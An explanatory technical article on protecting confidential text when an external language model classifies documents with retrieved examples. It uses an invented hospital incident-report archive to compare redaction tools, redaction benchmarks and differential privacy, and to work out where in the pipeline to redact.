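# Redaction and differential privacy when an external language model classifies confidential text with retrieved examples

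## How retrieval-augmented classification sends text to an outside provider

In retrieval-augmented classification, a language model is given a text to label, along with similar texts from an organisation's own records that already have labels. The method is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents from a store and adds them to the prompt, the model's input. It suits an organisation that has years of records labelled by hand but does not want to train a model on them.

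The model often runs on the computers of another company, the provider. Each classification then sends the provider a new document (the query text) and a few old ones (the retrieved examples). An organisation with confidential records can limit what it reveals by removing names, rewriting the text, adding random noise, taking a noisy vote among many answers, or ensuring that the provider never receives readable text. These methods protect different information from different people. For example, a guarantee about what the system's answers reveal may leave the prompts fully exposed to the provider.

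### From an archive of reports to a label

An imaginary hospital collects incident reports, which staff write when something has gone wrong or nearly has, and sorts them into six categories: falls, medication, equipment, delayed treatment, mistaken identity and violence. A new report has 120 words. The safety office has labelled several thousand old reports by hand, and the system fetches eight of them for each new report.

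The hospital is invented, but the task is common. Manual review of such reports takes time and expert knowledge. *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025) gives this as the reason for building a screening tool in radiation oncology, where clinical experts had scored 7,094 reports from one institution for severity. In *A Large Language Model-Based Approach for Coding Information from Free-Text* (2025), Rango, Lorenzoni and colleagues used a language model to extract where each fall happened and any resulting injury from an Italian health authority's free-text reports.

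*Privacy Issues and Privacy-preserving Mechanisms in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Bodea, 2025) divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing happens before any new report arrives. The hospital cleans its old reports and splits the long ones into chunks, though a report of 120 words usually needs no splitting. It passes each chunk or unsplit report to an embedding model, which returns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts about similar events get similar lists. The hospital stores each embedding with its report and label in a database built for similarity search.

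When a new report comes in, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers. The database compares this list with the stored ones and returns the eight closest. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot, 2025) used embeddings of 384 numbers and compared the query with every stored record. Larger systems often use approximate indexes, which search only part of the store and may miss a close match.

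The software then writes the prompt. In the layout that Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used for political texts, the category information comes first, then the retrieved examples with the most similar at the top, then the new document, and last an instruction to return only a label. The model answers with a word or two, and a small program checks that the answer is one of the permitted categories. Koskela and colleagues write the whole operation as

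$$\operatorname{argmax}_A \; \mathrm{LM}(A \mid R(X) + q)$$

where $X$ is the store, $R(X)$ the examples that the search returns, $q$ the query text, and the plus sign simply joins the texts end to end. The model picks the answer $A$ that it finds most probable given all of this.

### Why the examples help

Mishra and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a small model with openly available weights, to measure the effect of adding retrieved examples. They reported weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true labels the model finds. On short reports of political violence in Pakistan, sorted into 12 categories, the score was .548 with the written definitions alone and .774 after adding 20 retrieved examples. On sentences from party manifestos, sorted into 49 categories, eight examples raised the score from .404 to .551. On news articles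 about American protests, it rose only from .658 to .677. Examples chosen at random lowered the score in every comparison, so the gains came from the retrieved examples' similarity to the text being classified.

Mishra and colleagues also tried a plain vote, in which the new text takes the most common label among its retrieved neighbours. On the two tasks with large gains, the vote recovered between 74 and 93 per cent of the improvement without a language model. The language model helped most when the neighbours disagreed and the leading labels had similar support. Such disagreement is to be expected because texts with similar meanings can carry contradictory labels, which is the problem that motivates the selection method in *Learn to Select* (2025).

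The labels beside the examples matter as much as the texts. When Mishra and colleagues kept the retrieved texts but reassigned their labels, the score on the Pakistani reports fell from .774 to .455, even though the prompt still contained the correct definitions. To get the full benefit, the hospital therefore has to send the provider its past decision on each old report along with the report itself.

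### Why the model is often someone else's

Convenience is a large part of why a hospital would send text to an outside provider. Koskela and colleagues point out that learning from examples in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and that access through a provider's programming interface is typically enough. The hospital therefore needs no training run or large graphics processors. Providers also tend to offer their strongest models only as hosted services, so a customer who wants to use one has to send text to the provider.

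Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, o3 and Grok 3 on finding the root causes of 19 radiation oncology incidents from their narratives. Because those narratives were public, the study doesn't solve the confidentiality problem of sending a hospital's private archive to an outside provider.

Retrieval also weakens the accuracy argument for a larger model. On the Pakistani reports, Llama-3.3-70B beat Mistral-7B by .156 when both had only the definitions, but by .032 with 20 examples in the prompt. Both are open-weight models and neither is a frontier model, so the comparison doesn't show how much a frontier model would add. It does suggest that a hospital should try the neighbour vote and a small local model on its own reports before deciding that it needs a provider.

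### What leaves the hospital

If the hospital uses outside services for every step, they receive the following.

| Service | When | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding service | Once, during indexing | The text of every past report |
| Embedding service | At each classification | The 120-word query text |
| Hosted database, if there is one | During indexing | The embeddings, and normally the reports and labels stored with them |
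| Hosted database, if there is one | At each classification | The embedding of the query text |
| Language-model provider | At each classification | The instructions and category definitions, eight past reports with their labels, and the query text |

Suppose the old reports are as long as the new one. The prompt then contains 1,080 words of incident text, of which 960 describe events the hospital dealt with long ago. At 500 new reports a month, the provider also receives 4,000 copies of old reports each month, many of them repeats. Protecting only the new report would leave eight ninths of the text unprotected.

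It is easy to overlook that an embedding service receives text, because it returns only numbers. In *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, researchers at the Mayo Clinic built a comparable system for drafting the conclusions of radiology reports and generated GPT-based embeddings for a bank of 11,399 past reports. When an outside company runs the embedding model, a step like this sends it the whole archive before the first classification. The hospital can avoid that by running the embedding model itself. The models that Koskela and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues used for this step are small and openly available. The language-model provider would still receive the nine reports in each prompt.

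### Three observers

Calling such a system private means little without specifying who the information is hidden from, and there are at least three possibilities.

One possible attacker is someone who sees the labels, such as a ward manager who reads them or an outsider with permission to submit texts. They never see the archive but can probe it, for instance by submitting variations of a suspected incident and watching whether the label changes. Bodea describes a membership inference attack as querying a model to find out whether a particular record was in its training or retrieval data. An attacker learns little from one label chosen from six, but may learn more from thousands of them.

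The provider is in a different position. It has no need to infer anything from the labels, because it receives the reports themselves.

Confidential text may also reach anyone who later obtains the provider's records, such as a thief, a dishonest employee, or a litigant with a court order. They can get only what the provider kept. Bodea found that industry publications treat logs and cached prompts as a major risk. A provider's promise to delete prompts quickly is meant to limit this exposure, but the provider still receives the same text.

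Protection against one of these observers need not hold against another. Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, prove a guarantee against an adversary who can ask the system any question but has no direct access to the documents, which describes the person who sees the answer. If the hospital ran the same method on a provider's model, the guarantee for the answers would still hold, but the provider would read every retrieved report. Koskela and colleagues assume that the model retains nothing from earlier interactions, so their analysis does not consider whoever later holds the records. NIST, the American standards agency, explains in its post *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* that differential privacy gives no protection if someone hacks the server that holds the data, because it covers only the program's output.

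Conversely, even if the provider deleted every prompt within a second, an outsider who collected labels over time could still learn about the archive.

### Confidential text without a name in it

Most privacy tools start from personal data. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) warns its researchers that sending personally identifiable information to a cloud-hosted model may breach policy or regulation. It defines this information as names, addresses, telephone numbers, dates of birth, government identity numbers and any other data that can identify a specific individual. Such a list leads naturally to redaction, which finds these items in the text and replaces them with placeholders such as [NAME].

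Organisations also keep secrets that concern no particular person. Bodea distinguishes private information, which belongs to an individual or entity, from confidential information, which one party shares with another on the understanding that it will stay secret. Trade secrets are confidential without being personal. An incident report might also reveal an unannounced merger with the sentence "Night cover was thin because the unit moves across the river in March, after the two boards sign." A redaction tool that looks for personal data would leave this sentence untouched because it contains no name or identity number, but anyone who knows the local hospitals could work out that two of them are about to merge.

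According to Bodea, confidential information stops being confidential once it becomes public, while private information stays private even after exposure. A record of the merger in a provider's logs is therefore dangerous until the merger is announced, but a record of a patient's diagnosis may be dangerous for the rest of the patient's life.

### Differential privacy

Redaction depends on judging which words are sensitive. Differential privacy instead limits how much any single record can influence the output of a computation, whatever the record contains. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced the idea, begins with a trusted server that holds a sensitive database. When someone asks a question, the server adds random noise to the true answer before returning it.

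The definition compares neighbouring datasets, which are two datasets that differ in one record. For the hospital they could be the archive with and without a certain fall report. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set of possible outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

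The inequality must hold in both directions, since either dataset can be $D$. Someone who sees the output therefore can't tell with any confidence whether the fall report was in the archive. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) stress in *Differential Privacy* that this is true however much computing power or outside knowledge that person has.

Epsilon, the privacy budget, limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of any output. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the output ignores the data and is useless. The factor is about 1.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 2.7 at 1, and 22,000 at 10. Koga and colleagues report useful answers at a budget of around 10, so a system can be differentially private and still offer a weak worst-case bound. Delta is a small allowance for failure, which practitioners usually set far below one divided by the number of records. Koskela and colleagues used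 0.00001.

Definitions of neighbouring datasets also differ. Fioretto and colleagues add or remove a record, whereas Koskela and colleagues substitute one record for another. A substitution is a removal followed by an addition, so the same procedure can have up to twice the epsilon under the substitution definition. Epsilon values from different papers therefore can't be compared directly without checking which definition each paper uses.

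A coin-flipping survey illustrates the definition. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed a slightly different version in 1965. The hospital asks nurses whether they have ever left an incident unreported. Each nurse flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If it lands heads, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A nurse who has left an incident unreported says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$ and $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1, with $\delta = 0$. Someone who gave even odds that a nurse had left an incident unreported should raise them only to three to one after hearing "yes". The hospital can still estimate the total. If 200 of 1,000 nurses have left an incident unreported, it should expect 150 "yes" answers from them and 200 from the other 800,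 and it can calculate the original 200 from the combined 350.

Repeated releases about the same data weaken the protection because, under the composition property, their epsilons add up. If the hospital asked one nurse the question ten times, with fresh coins each time, the total epsilon would be about 11 and the worst-case ratio would be $3^{10}$, or 59,049. Koga and colleagues cite a sharper theorem under which the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases, which helps when each release has a small epsilon. A classifier has this problem when it fetches the same old report for hundreds of new ones.

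Further computation on a differentially private output can't weaken its guarantee, provided the computation doesn't use the original data again. This property, called post-processing, covers only what happens after the noise is added. If the hospital adds noise to the final labels, the guarantee covers everyone who handles those labels afterwards, but it doesn't cover the provider's access to the reports, which came before any noise was added.

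The merger raises a separate problem because differential privacy protects individual records, and a secret may be spread over many of them. For datasets that differ in $k$ records, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If 40 incident reports mention the move across the river and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the factor is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, which gives the merger as a whole practically no protection. Differential privacy is designed to limit only what each record adds to the result. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of a smoker who takes part in a study linking smoking to cancer. The finding may raise his insurance premium, but this doesn't violate differential privacy because the study would have reached the same finding without him.

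Local differential privacy applies the same guarantee to each text before it leaves its owner, so the owner doesn't have to trust the recipient. OpenDP's *The Local Model* treats the recipient as an adversary, and this is the version that could protect text from an outside provider. The nurses' survey is an example, because each nurse adds the noise herself. It works because the hospital wants a total, and the noise in a thousand answers largely cancels out. NIST makes the same observation about Apple, which used local noise to estimate the popularity of emojis and got useful results only for the most popular ones. A classifier has to label each report separately, so the noise can't cancel out across reports.

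## Finding and replacing sensitive spans

Redaction starts with finding the sensitive spans in a report, the stretches of text that would identify someone or give away a secret. Suppose that the new report contains these lines:

> On 14 February Agnes Thorley (hospital number 4471-0926) fell beside her bed on Alder Ward. Staff nurse Dilys Penhale found her and rang her son on 01632 960417. The patient, who used to keep the lighthouse at the harbour mouth, had asked twice for help to reach the toilet. Night cover was thin because the unit moves across the river in March, after the two boards sign.

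The two names, the date, the hospital number and the telephone number are ordinary targets for redaction. The lighthouse is a quasi-identifier, a detail that contains no name but could single out the patient when combined with other details. The last sentence reveals the merger.

### From fixed patterns to language models

The simplest detectors match fixed patterns. A pattern describes the shape of a string, such as five digits, a space and six more digits, and the software marks everything in the report with that shape. It can check some numbers further. For example, the last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so a program can rule out about nine in ten random strings of the right length. Patterns are fast, and when one fails it is usually easy to see why. But they depend on local formats. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) points out that American and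 British telephone numbers need different patterns. Patterns also can't find names such as "Dilys Penhale", because names have no fixed shape.

An entity recogniser is a model that uses the surrounding words to find names. It is trained on texts in which people have marked the persons, places and organisations. It splits the report into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and tags each one as the beginning of a name, the inside of a name or neither. In "Agnes Thorley fell", the tags would be beginning, inside and neither, and the software joins the first two tokens into one span. Context also helps to separate Jordan the person from Jordan the country, an example from Garza and colleagues. However, a standard recogniser labels names whether or not they are private, so it tags a patient's name and a prime minister's name in the same way.

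Small dedicated models apply the same tagging method to categories chosen for privacy. OpenAI (2026) released one of these, Privacy Filter, in April. It has eight categories and produces 33 scores for each token: one for ordinary text, and four for each category, according to whether the token begins a span, continues it, ends it or forms a whole span. A decoder then picks the best-scoring sequence of tags for the whole text, excluding invalid sequences, such as those where a span ends before it begins. Users can adjust the decoder to redact more, which catches more identifiers but also hides more harmless words.

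A general language model can redact text by following a written instruction, without a fixed list of categories. The merger sentence needs something like this, because the rule covering it would be "remove anything that hints at an unannounced change to the organisation". However, Garza and colleagues found that open models without extra training often failed to return a masked sentence at all. Some of the generative redactors they tested also added placeholders where there was nothing to hide, such as a [NAME] after "Thank you for your interest".

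In *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning*, Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Phi 3.5, to apply plain-language redaction rules and give a reason for each redaction. A reviewer can then check which rule led to each one. The team used Claude to write the rules and redact the training documents, so a hospital that used the same method with its own reports would send those reports to an outside company during training.

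A hospital that sends a report to any hosted redactor has already disclosed it, even if the redacted version is perfect. Garza and colleagues make the same objection to commercial redaction services such as Amazon's and Google's. The hospital might have a stricter contract with the redaction company than with the language-model provider, but it would then have to trust two outside companies. To keep the original text from both, it has to run the redactor on its own machines.

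Staff can also take part in the decision. *Rescriber* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a browser extension in which a smaller language model helps people find and remove personal details in what they type to a chatbot. A safety officer could plausibly check 500 new reports a month with such a tool, but checking several thousand archived reports would be a separate project.

### What goes in place of a span

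After finding a span, the software can delete it, replace it with a placeholder or an invented value, or make it less specific. The table shows the result of each method on the first sentence of the report.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletion | On (hospital number ) fell beside her bed on Alder Ward. |
| Typed placeholders | On [DATE] [NAME] (hospital number [ID]) fell beside her bed on Alder Ward. |
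| Surrogates | On 9 February Joan Whitcombe (hospital number 8316-2750) fell beside her bed on Alder Ward. |
| Generalisation | In winter a patient fell beside her bed on Alder Ward. |

All four versions still describe a fall, but the choice matters more for the hospital's other categories. For example, a report of mistaken identity might read "Thorley received Thornley's tablets". Deletion leaves "received 's tablets", and plain placeholders give "[NAME] received [NAME]'s tablets", which could describe a normal drug round. Numbered placeholders, [NAME_1] and [NAME_2], keep the mix-up visible, although the numbering gives the provider some information. Surrogates also keep the two people apart, but "Whitcombe received Desai's tablets" loses the similarity between the names, which probably caused the error.

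Replacing times causes a similar problem in reports of delayed treatment. If the software replaces each time with a random one, a six-hour wait can become ten minutes. Shifting all the times in a report by the same amount preserves the delay.

Surrogates help hide a real name that the detector misses, because it looks like another invented name. Among placeholders, it would be plainly real. The provider still receives the real name, but it can't be sure that any name it sees is real.

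A redaction system can also keep a local table that links each placeholder to the original value. If the model's answer contains "[NAME_1] needs a follow-up call", the hospital's software uses the table to replace [NAME_1] with "Agnes Thorley". Arunagiri and colleagues call this reversible redaction, as opposed to irreversible redaction, where nobody can recover the content. A chatbot that drafts letters needs such a table, but a classifier that returns one of six labels doesn't, because the label contains nothing to restore and the hospital still has the original report. The hospital can therefore discard the table after each prompt and have one fewer sensitive file to protect.

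### Privacy Filter and Rampart

Privacy Filter's eight categories are private persons, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and "secrets", which are passwords and access keys. Changing the categories requires further training. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, and its licence allows commercial use.

OpenAI's announcement demonstrates Privacy Filter on a planning email. The tool replaces the names, the contact details, a file number and the date of a product launch, but leaves in the fact that there will be a launch. The result would probably be similar for the hospital's report, because the tool has categories that could cover all five ordinary targets but none for the move across the river.

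OpenAI reports Privacy Filter's recall (the share of identifiers in the text that it finds), precision (the share of its redactions that are correct) and F1 (which combines the two). On PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of synthetic texts, Privacy Filter had 98.0 per cent recall and an F1 of 96.0 per cent. But on SPY, a synthetic set of medical consultations and legal questions, recall was 79.5 per cent and F1 was 54.5 per cent.

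Recall also depends heavily on the surrounding words. When OpenAI tested telephone numbers, recall was 91.9 per cent with a clue before the number, such as "This is my home landline number", 57.4 per cent with the clue after it, and 31.8 per cent with no clue. Incident reports are often written in a hurry, and a nurse who writes "Son 01632 960417" gives the model little context. OpenAI describes the tool as an aid to redaction rather than a guarantee of anonymity, and advises human review for medical and other sensitive text.

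The US government's National Design Studio released *Rampart* in June 2026. It combines fixed patterns with a 14.7-megabyte model that runs in a web browser. The patterns catch social security numbers, payment cards, email addresses and internet addresses. The model then looks for names, telephone numbers, street addresses and other identity numbers. Rampart replaces the sensitive values it detects with numbered placeholders and can restore the originals on the user's device.

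Rampart is designed to protect people who type their own details into an assistant, so it keeps information the assistant might need, such as towns, postcodes, dates and ages. Even if it worked perfectly, it would therefore leave "14 February" in the hospital's report.

According to its documentation, Rampart missed 2,082 of 131,707 private terms in 30,000 held-out synthetic texts in seven languages, a recall of 98.4 per cent. Recall was much lower for some kinds of identifier. The model found about 67.6 per cent of government-style identity numbers, which have no checksum for a pattern to verify, and the hospital's own patient numbers may have the same weakness. It found nearly all names in Latin script but only 13.7 per cent of names in other scripts. National Design Studio states that Rampart doesn't detect indirect identifiers, such as a rare disease together with a postcode, so the lighthouse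 would stay in the report.

### RedactionBench

Tool makers' own tests are hard to compare because each maker tends to use its own categories. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on the same 200 documents, including discharge summaries, tax forms, emails and server logs. About half are based on real documents, with invented values for the sensitive details. Annotators marked a span as mandatory if a tool should redact it in any setting, and as contextual if the right choice depends on who will read the text and why.

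Their measure, R-Score, runs from 0 to 1:

$$R = \frac{\text{coverage of mandatory entities}}{\text{number of mandatory entities} + \text{contextual penalties} + \text{false-positive penalties}}$$

Suppose the annotators had marked the five ordinary targets in the hospital's report as mandatory and the clause about the lighthouse as contextual. A tool covers four of the five and also masks the word "toilet" by mistake. The false positive adds 1 to the denominator, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. If the tool also masks half of the lighthouse clause, the uncovered half adds another 0.5 and the score falls to 4/6.5, or 0.62. The score would stay at 0.67 if the tool masked the whole clause or none of it.

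R-Score therefore measures how accurately a tool handles the clear cases, and users have to judge the contextual ones themselves. A tool could score 1 and still let the provider learn that the patient was once a lighthouse keeper, and a detail like that can be enough to identify someone in a fully redacted text. The score also can't be converted into a miss rate, because it falls when a tool redacts too much as well as too little.

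The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.71. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.66 and Privacy Filter 0.58, about the same as Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters. These averages include code, logs and other machine-readable files, on which most of the models did badly. On the 16 medical documents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84, Privacy Filter 0.74 and GPT-5.4 0.66. Sixteen documents are too few to establish a ranking, but they suggest that a small local tool compares better with large models on medical prose than the overall scores imply. To redact with Claude or GPT-5.4, the hospital would also have to send the unredacted reports to Anthropic or OpenAI. GLM-5.1, whose weights are public, scored 0.80 on the medical documents, but it has 754 billion parameters and would need expensive hardware.

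Brynjólfsson and colleagues also asked 85 people with university degrees to redact parts of the documents. They redacted 89.4 per cent of the mandatory items and 47.7 per cent of the contextual items, and left 94.1 per cent of the harmless text alone. Some people hid nearly all of the contextual items and others hid hardly any, so the 47.7 per cent figure reflects different ideas of privacy more than carelessness. Better software won't settle that disagreement, so the hospital has to set a written rule on whether ward names, job histories and plans to move are confidential.

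### When the secret is a fact

*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026), a different benchmark with a confusingly similar name, comes closer to the problem of the merger. It pairs 187 security policies with 514 texts that people had written for other purposes: 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State and 36 student essays. One policy covers instructors' names, and another covers a company's strategic plans in general.

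Jeon and colleagues then listed 8,053 propositions, small facts that a reader could infer from the texts, and marked which policies, if any, each one broke. For the hospital's report, one would be "two hospitals are about to merge", although the report never uses the word "merge". After a system had redacted a text, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each proposition could still be inferred. The security score is the share of sensitive propositions that the redaction removed, and the utility score is the share of harmless ones that survived. The judge was wrong on under 3 per cent of the propositions with known answers used to check it.

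Masking words and phrases gave security scores between 35.9 and 51.6 per cent across 11 language models. For all but one of the models, more than half of the sensitive facts could still be inferred. Larger models did no better than small ones, and the highest score came from Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary workstation. Jeon and colleagues suggest that masking may have reached a ceiling, which seems plausible because a reader can often reconstruct a missing phrase from the sentences around it.

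Letting the model rewrite the text removed more. GPT-5-mini reached the highest security score, 80.9 per cent, after two rounds of rewriting, but only 37.6 per cent of the harmless facts survived. That loss may be acceptable for a classifier if the surviving facts include the one that determines the label. RedacBench's utility score counts every harmless fact equally, so it doesn't measure how many reports would still get the right label.

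### Why scores on synthetic text run higher

Privacy Filter's F1 of 96 per cent and its R-Score of 0.58 measure different things, so part of the gap between them comes from the scoring. But tools also do worse on unfamiliar text when the measure stays the same. Garza and colleagues compared an entity recogniser with a range of language models on 1,000 synthetic texts. The recogniser had a recall of 98.2 per cent, while the best language model had 98.1 per cent and made fewer false redactions. They then tested four systems on an outside set of English texts not used in training, and recall fell to between 69 and 78 per cent. They conclude that language models generalise well. Their Spanish and Italian results, where the language models' recall was between 88 and 99 per cent, support this better than the results on the outside set do.

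One reason is that training and test texts often come from the same source. National Design Studio trained Rampart on about 1.4 million texts from a synthetic collection and tested it on 30,000 others from that collection. The test texts were new to the model, but they had the same style as the training texts and introduced names and numbers in the same ways.

Synthetic identifiers can also be too easy to spot. Brynjólfsson and colleagues found telephone numbers with the fictional American exchange 555, sequential account numbers, and the same few surnames repeated. They corrected these in their own documents and report seeing them in many other benchmarks. Synthetic texts are often short and contain few marked items. The typical sample in three popular synthetic collections has three to seven, compared with 108 in RedactionBench.

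Scores also depend on the labelling rules. The SPY collection marks only information about the person asking the question, so Privacy Filter lost precision whenever it redacted somebody else's name. When OpenAI trained it further on a tenth of SPY's training texts, its F1 rose from 54.5 to 96.2 per cent. The hospital could probably get a similar gain by labelling some of its own reports and training the filter on them, but the improved score would apply only to similar reports labelled by the same rules.

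Synthetic benchmarks sometimes understate a tool's performance. OpenAI found roughly 10,000 spans in PII-Masking-300k that Privacy Filter had correctly detected but that were missing from the benchmark's labels. Leaving these out of the scoring raised F1 from 96.0 to 97.4 per cent. The correction is small compared with the losses on unfamiliar text.

### Nine reports in every prompt

Published recall figures usually concern one identifier at a time. A retrieval-augmented prompt contains many, because it includes eight old reports as well as the new one. If each report has five identifiers, the prompt has 45. With recall $r$ and errors that are independent of one another, the chance that at least one identifier reaches the provider is

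$$1 - r^{45}$$

At 98 per cent recall, the probability of missing at least one of 45 sensitive spans is $1 - 0.98^{45}$, or about 60 per cent, if misses are independent. For the new report alone, it would be about 10 per cent.

| Recall | Prompts with at least one miss | Average misses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 4% | 0.05 |
| 99% | 36% | 0.45 |
| 98% | 60% | 0.9 |
| 95% | 90% | 2.3 |
| 78% | almost all | 9.9 |

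The last row uses the best recall that Garza and colleagues measured on outside English text. At 98 per cent recall, about 300 of the 500 prompts sent each month would contain a real identifier. To bring that share below 5 per cent, the hospital would need a recall of nearly 99.9 per cent.

screenpipe's *pii redactor*, a small local model, comes with a benchmark that counts whole strings instead of single identifiers. A string passes only if the tool catches everything in it. On this developer's own test, GPT-5.5 passed 90.7 per cent of strings, the local model 86.7 per cent and Microsoft Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, 35.4 per cent. If each of the hospital's nine reports were as difficult as one of these strings, and errors in different reports were independent, at least one identifier would escape in 58 per cent of prompts with GPT-5.5 and 72 per cent with the local model.

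In practice, a tool's errors are correlated. A tool that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it again, and a tool that doesn't recognise the format of the hospital's patient numbers may miss them in every report. Retrieval strengthens this correlation because it selects similar reports, which may come from the same ward or even concern the same patient.

When misses are correlated, their average number stays the same but they are concentrated in fewer prompts. In an extreme case, the tool has a 2 per cent chance of missing all five identifiers in a report and otherwise catches all five. Then only about 17 per cent of prompts would contain a miss, instead of 60 per cent. Those prompts would expose more than five identifiers on average, and exposing a name together with a telephone number and a hospital number is more harmful than exposing any one of them alone.

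Correlated errors also limit the benefit of a second detector. If two tools each miss 2 per cent of identifiers and their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.04 per cent, and fewer than 2 per cent of prompts contain an identifier that both missed. Two models trained on the same synthetic collection are likely to miss many of the same identifiers, so the real gain would be smaller. Combining a model with a fixed pattern for the hospital's own number format works better, because the two fail for different reasons. Predictable errors are also easier to fix. If staff notice that the tool misses patient numbers, one new pattern can correct the problem in every report.

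The hospital can estimate its own miss rate by having staff mark the identifiers in a sample of reports and then running the tool on them. If 200 reports contain 1,000 identifiers and the tool misses 20, the measured miss rate is 2 per cent, but with a sample of this size the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 per cent. For a prompt with 45 identifiers, the chance of at least one miss would then be between about 44 and 75 per cent, if errors are independent. Correlated errors would make the estimate even less certain.

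Even an exact miss rate would be an average over the sampled reports. A patient with a kind of name the tool rarely recognises could face a risk far higher than 2 per cent. The miss rate also offers no formal guarantee like differential privacy's.

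## Redacting before indexing or before the prompt, and what embeddings reveal

The hospital can redact the old reports before indexing them, the new report when it arrives, the finished prompt, or the model's answer. This choice determines which outside companies receive the original text, because the embedding service, the hosted database and the language-model provider each receive text at a different stage.

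### Four places for the redactor

The table assumes that the hospital uses outside companies for all three services, keeps the reports in the hosted database and redacts at only one point. "Redacted" text still contains whatever the redactor missed.

| Redaction applied to | Embedding service receives | Hosted database holds | Language-model provider receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old reports, before indexing | Redacted old reports, original new report | Redacted old reports | Redacted examples, original new report |
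| New report, before the search | Original old reports, redacted new report | Original old reports | Original examples, redacted new report |
| Finished prompt | Original old and new reports | Original old reports | Redacted examples, redacted new report |
| Answer | Original old and new reports | Original old reports | Original examples, original new report |

The hospital redacts the archive only once, so staff have time to check the result. But if the redactor misses a name, the provider receives that name every time the search fetches the report, and switching to a better redactor means rebuilding the index. The hospital also needs to redact the new report before the search. With both redacted, no outside company receives the original text, except for any details the redactor missed.

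*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes redacting the finished prompt, with the redactor placed between the software that assembles the prompt and the software that sends it. The provider, the application's logs and the debugging traces all receive the same placeholders, which also limits what a thief could later find in those records. The software often has a record of whose data it is handling. If the hospital's system links each incident report to a patient record, the redactor can search for "Agnes Thorley" and "4471-0926" without relying on a model to recognise them. It would still need another method to find the nurse's name.

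Redacting the prompt comes too late to protect text from an outside embedding service or database. If the hospital runs both itself, redacting at this stage works well, because the search can use the original text and only the redacted prompt leaves the hospital.

Redacting only the answer does not hide confidential text from the provider, which has already received the prompt. It can hide names from the reader of a summary, but a classifier's label contains nothing to redact.

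Someone who sees only the labels can probe the archive under any of the four placements, because a redacted report still influences the labels of similar new reports.

### Redacting the documents or the answer

Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026), in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, compared redacting the stored documents with redacting the answer. They used 800 documents: 300 BBC news articles, 300 Enron emails and 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their system used an OpenAI embedding model, the hosted database Pinecone and GPT-4o-mini. They asked GPT-4o-mini to summarise each document and, in a separate task, to list the private information in it.

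Three of the six methods changed the spans that Presidio detected. One deleted them, one replaced them with typed placeholders, and one had GPT-3.5 fill the placeholders with invented values. The other three methods were differentially private. 1-Diffractor and DP-MLM replace words at random, and DP-Prompt has a language model paraphrase the text with added randomness. Bodea and colleagues ran each differentially private method at three privacy settings, and the table gives the results for the strongest setting.

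The first number in each cell is ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the wording of the summary matches a summary of the original document. The second is a leakage score from 0 to 100 that GPT-4o-mini assigned, where lower is better. "Before" means redacting the stored documents, and "after" means redacting the answer.

| Method | BBC before | BBC after | Enron before | Enron after | Court before | Court after |
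|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.47 / 8 | 0.93 / 23 | 0.33 / 31 | 0.95 / 38 | 0.50 / 40 | 0.96 / 57 |
| Placeholders | 0.46 / 36 | 0.89 / 29 | 0.33 / 48 | 0.92 / 43 | 0.51 / 59 | 0.94 / 67 |
| Invented values | 0.38 / 14 | 0.61 / 11 | 0.26 / 30 | 0.62 / 18 | 0.50 / 34 | 0.74 / 26 |
| 1-Diffractor | 0.47 / 44 | 0.76 / 41 | 0.47 / 57 | 0.78 / 64 | 0.45 / 71 | 0.80 / 78 |
| DP-Prompt | 0.31 / 19 | 0.42 / 15 | 0.35 / 18 | 0.53 / 24 | 0.27 / 17 | 0.08 / 9 |
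| DP-MLM | 0.33 / 25 | 0.40 / 28 | 0.36 / 33 | 0.45 / 38 | 0.32 / 23 | 0.43 / 35 |

Bodea and colleagues conclude that the simpler methods generally give better results than the differentially private ones. Deletion has the best overall record, although on the court cases DP-Prompt and DP-MLM leaked much less. To compare methods, they divide the leakage avoided by the usefulness lost:

$$\text{trade-off} = \frac{1 - \text{leakage}/100}{1 - \text{utility}}$$

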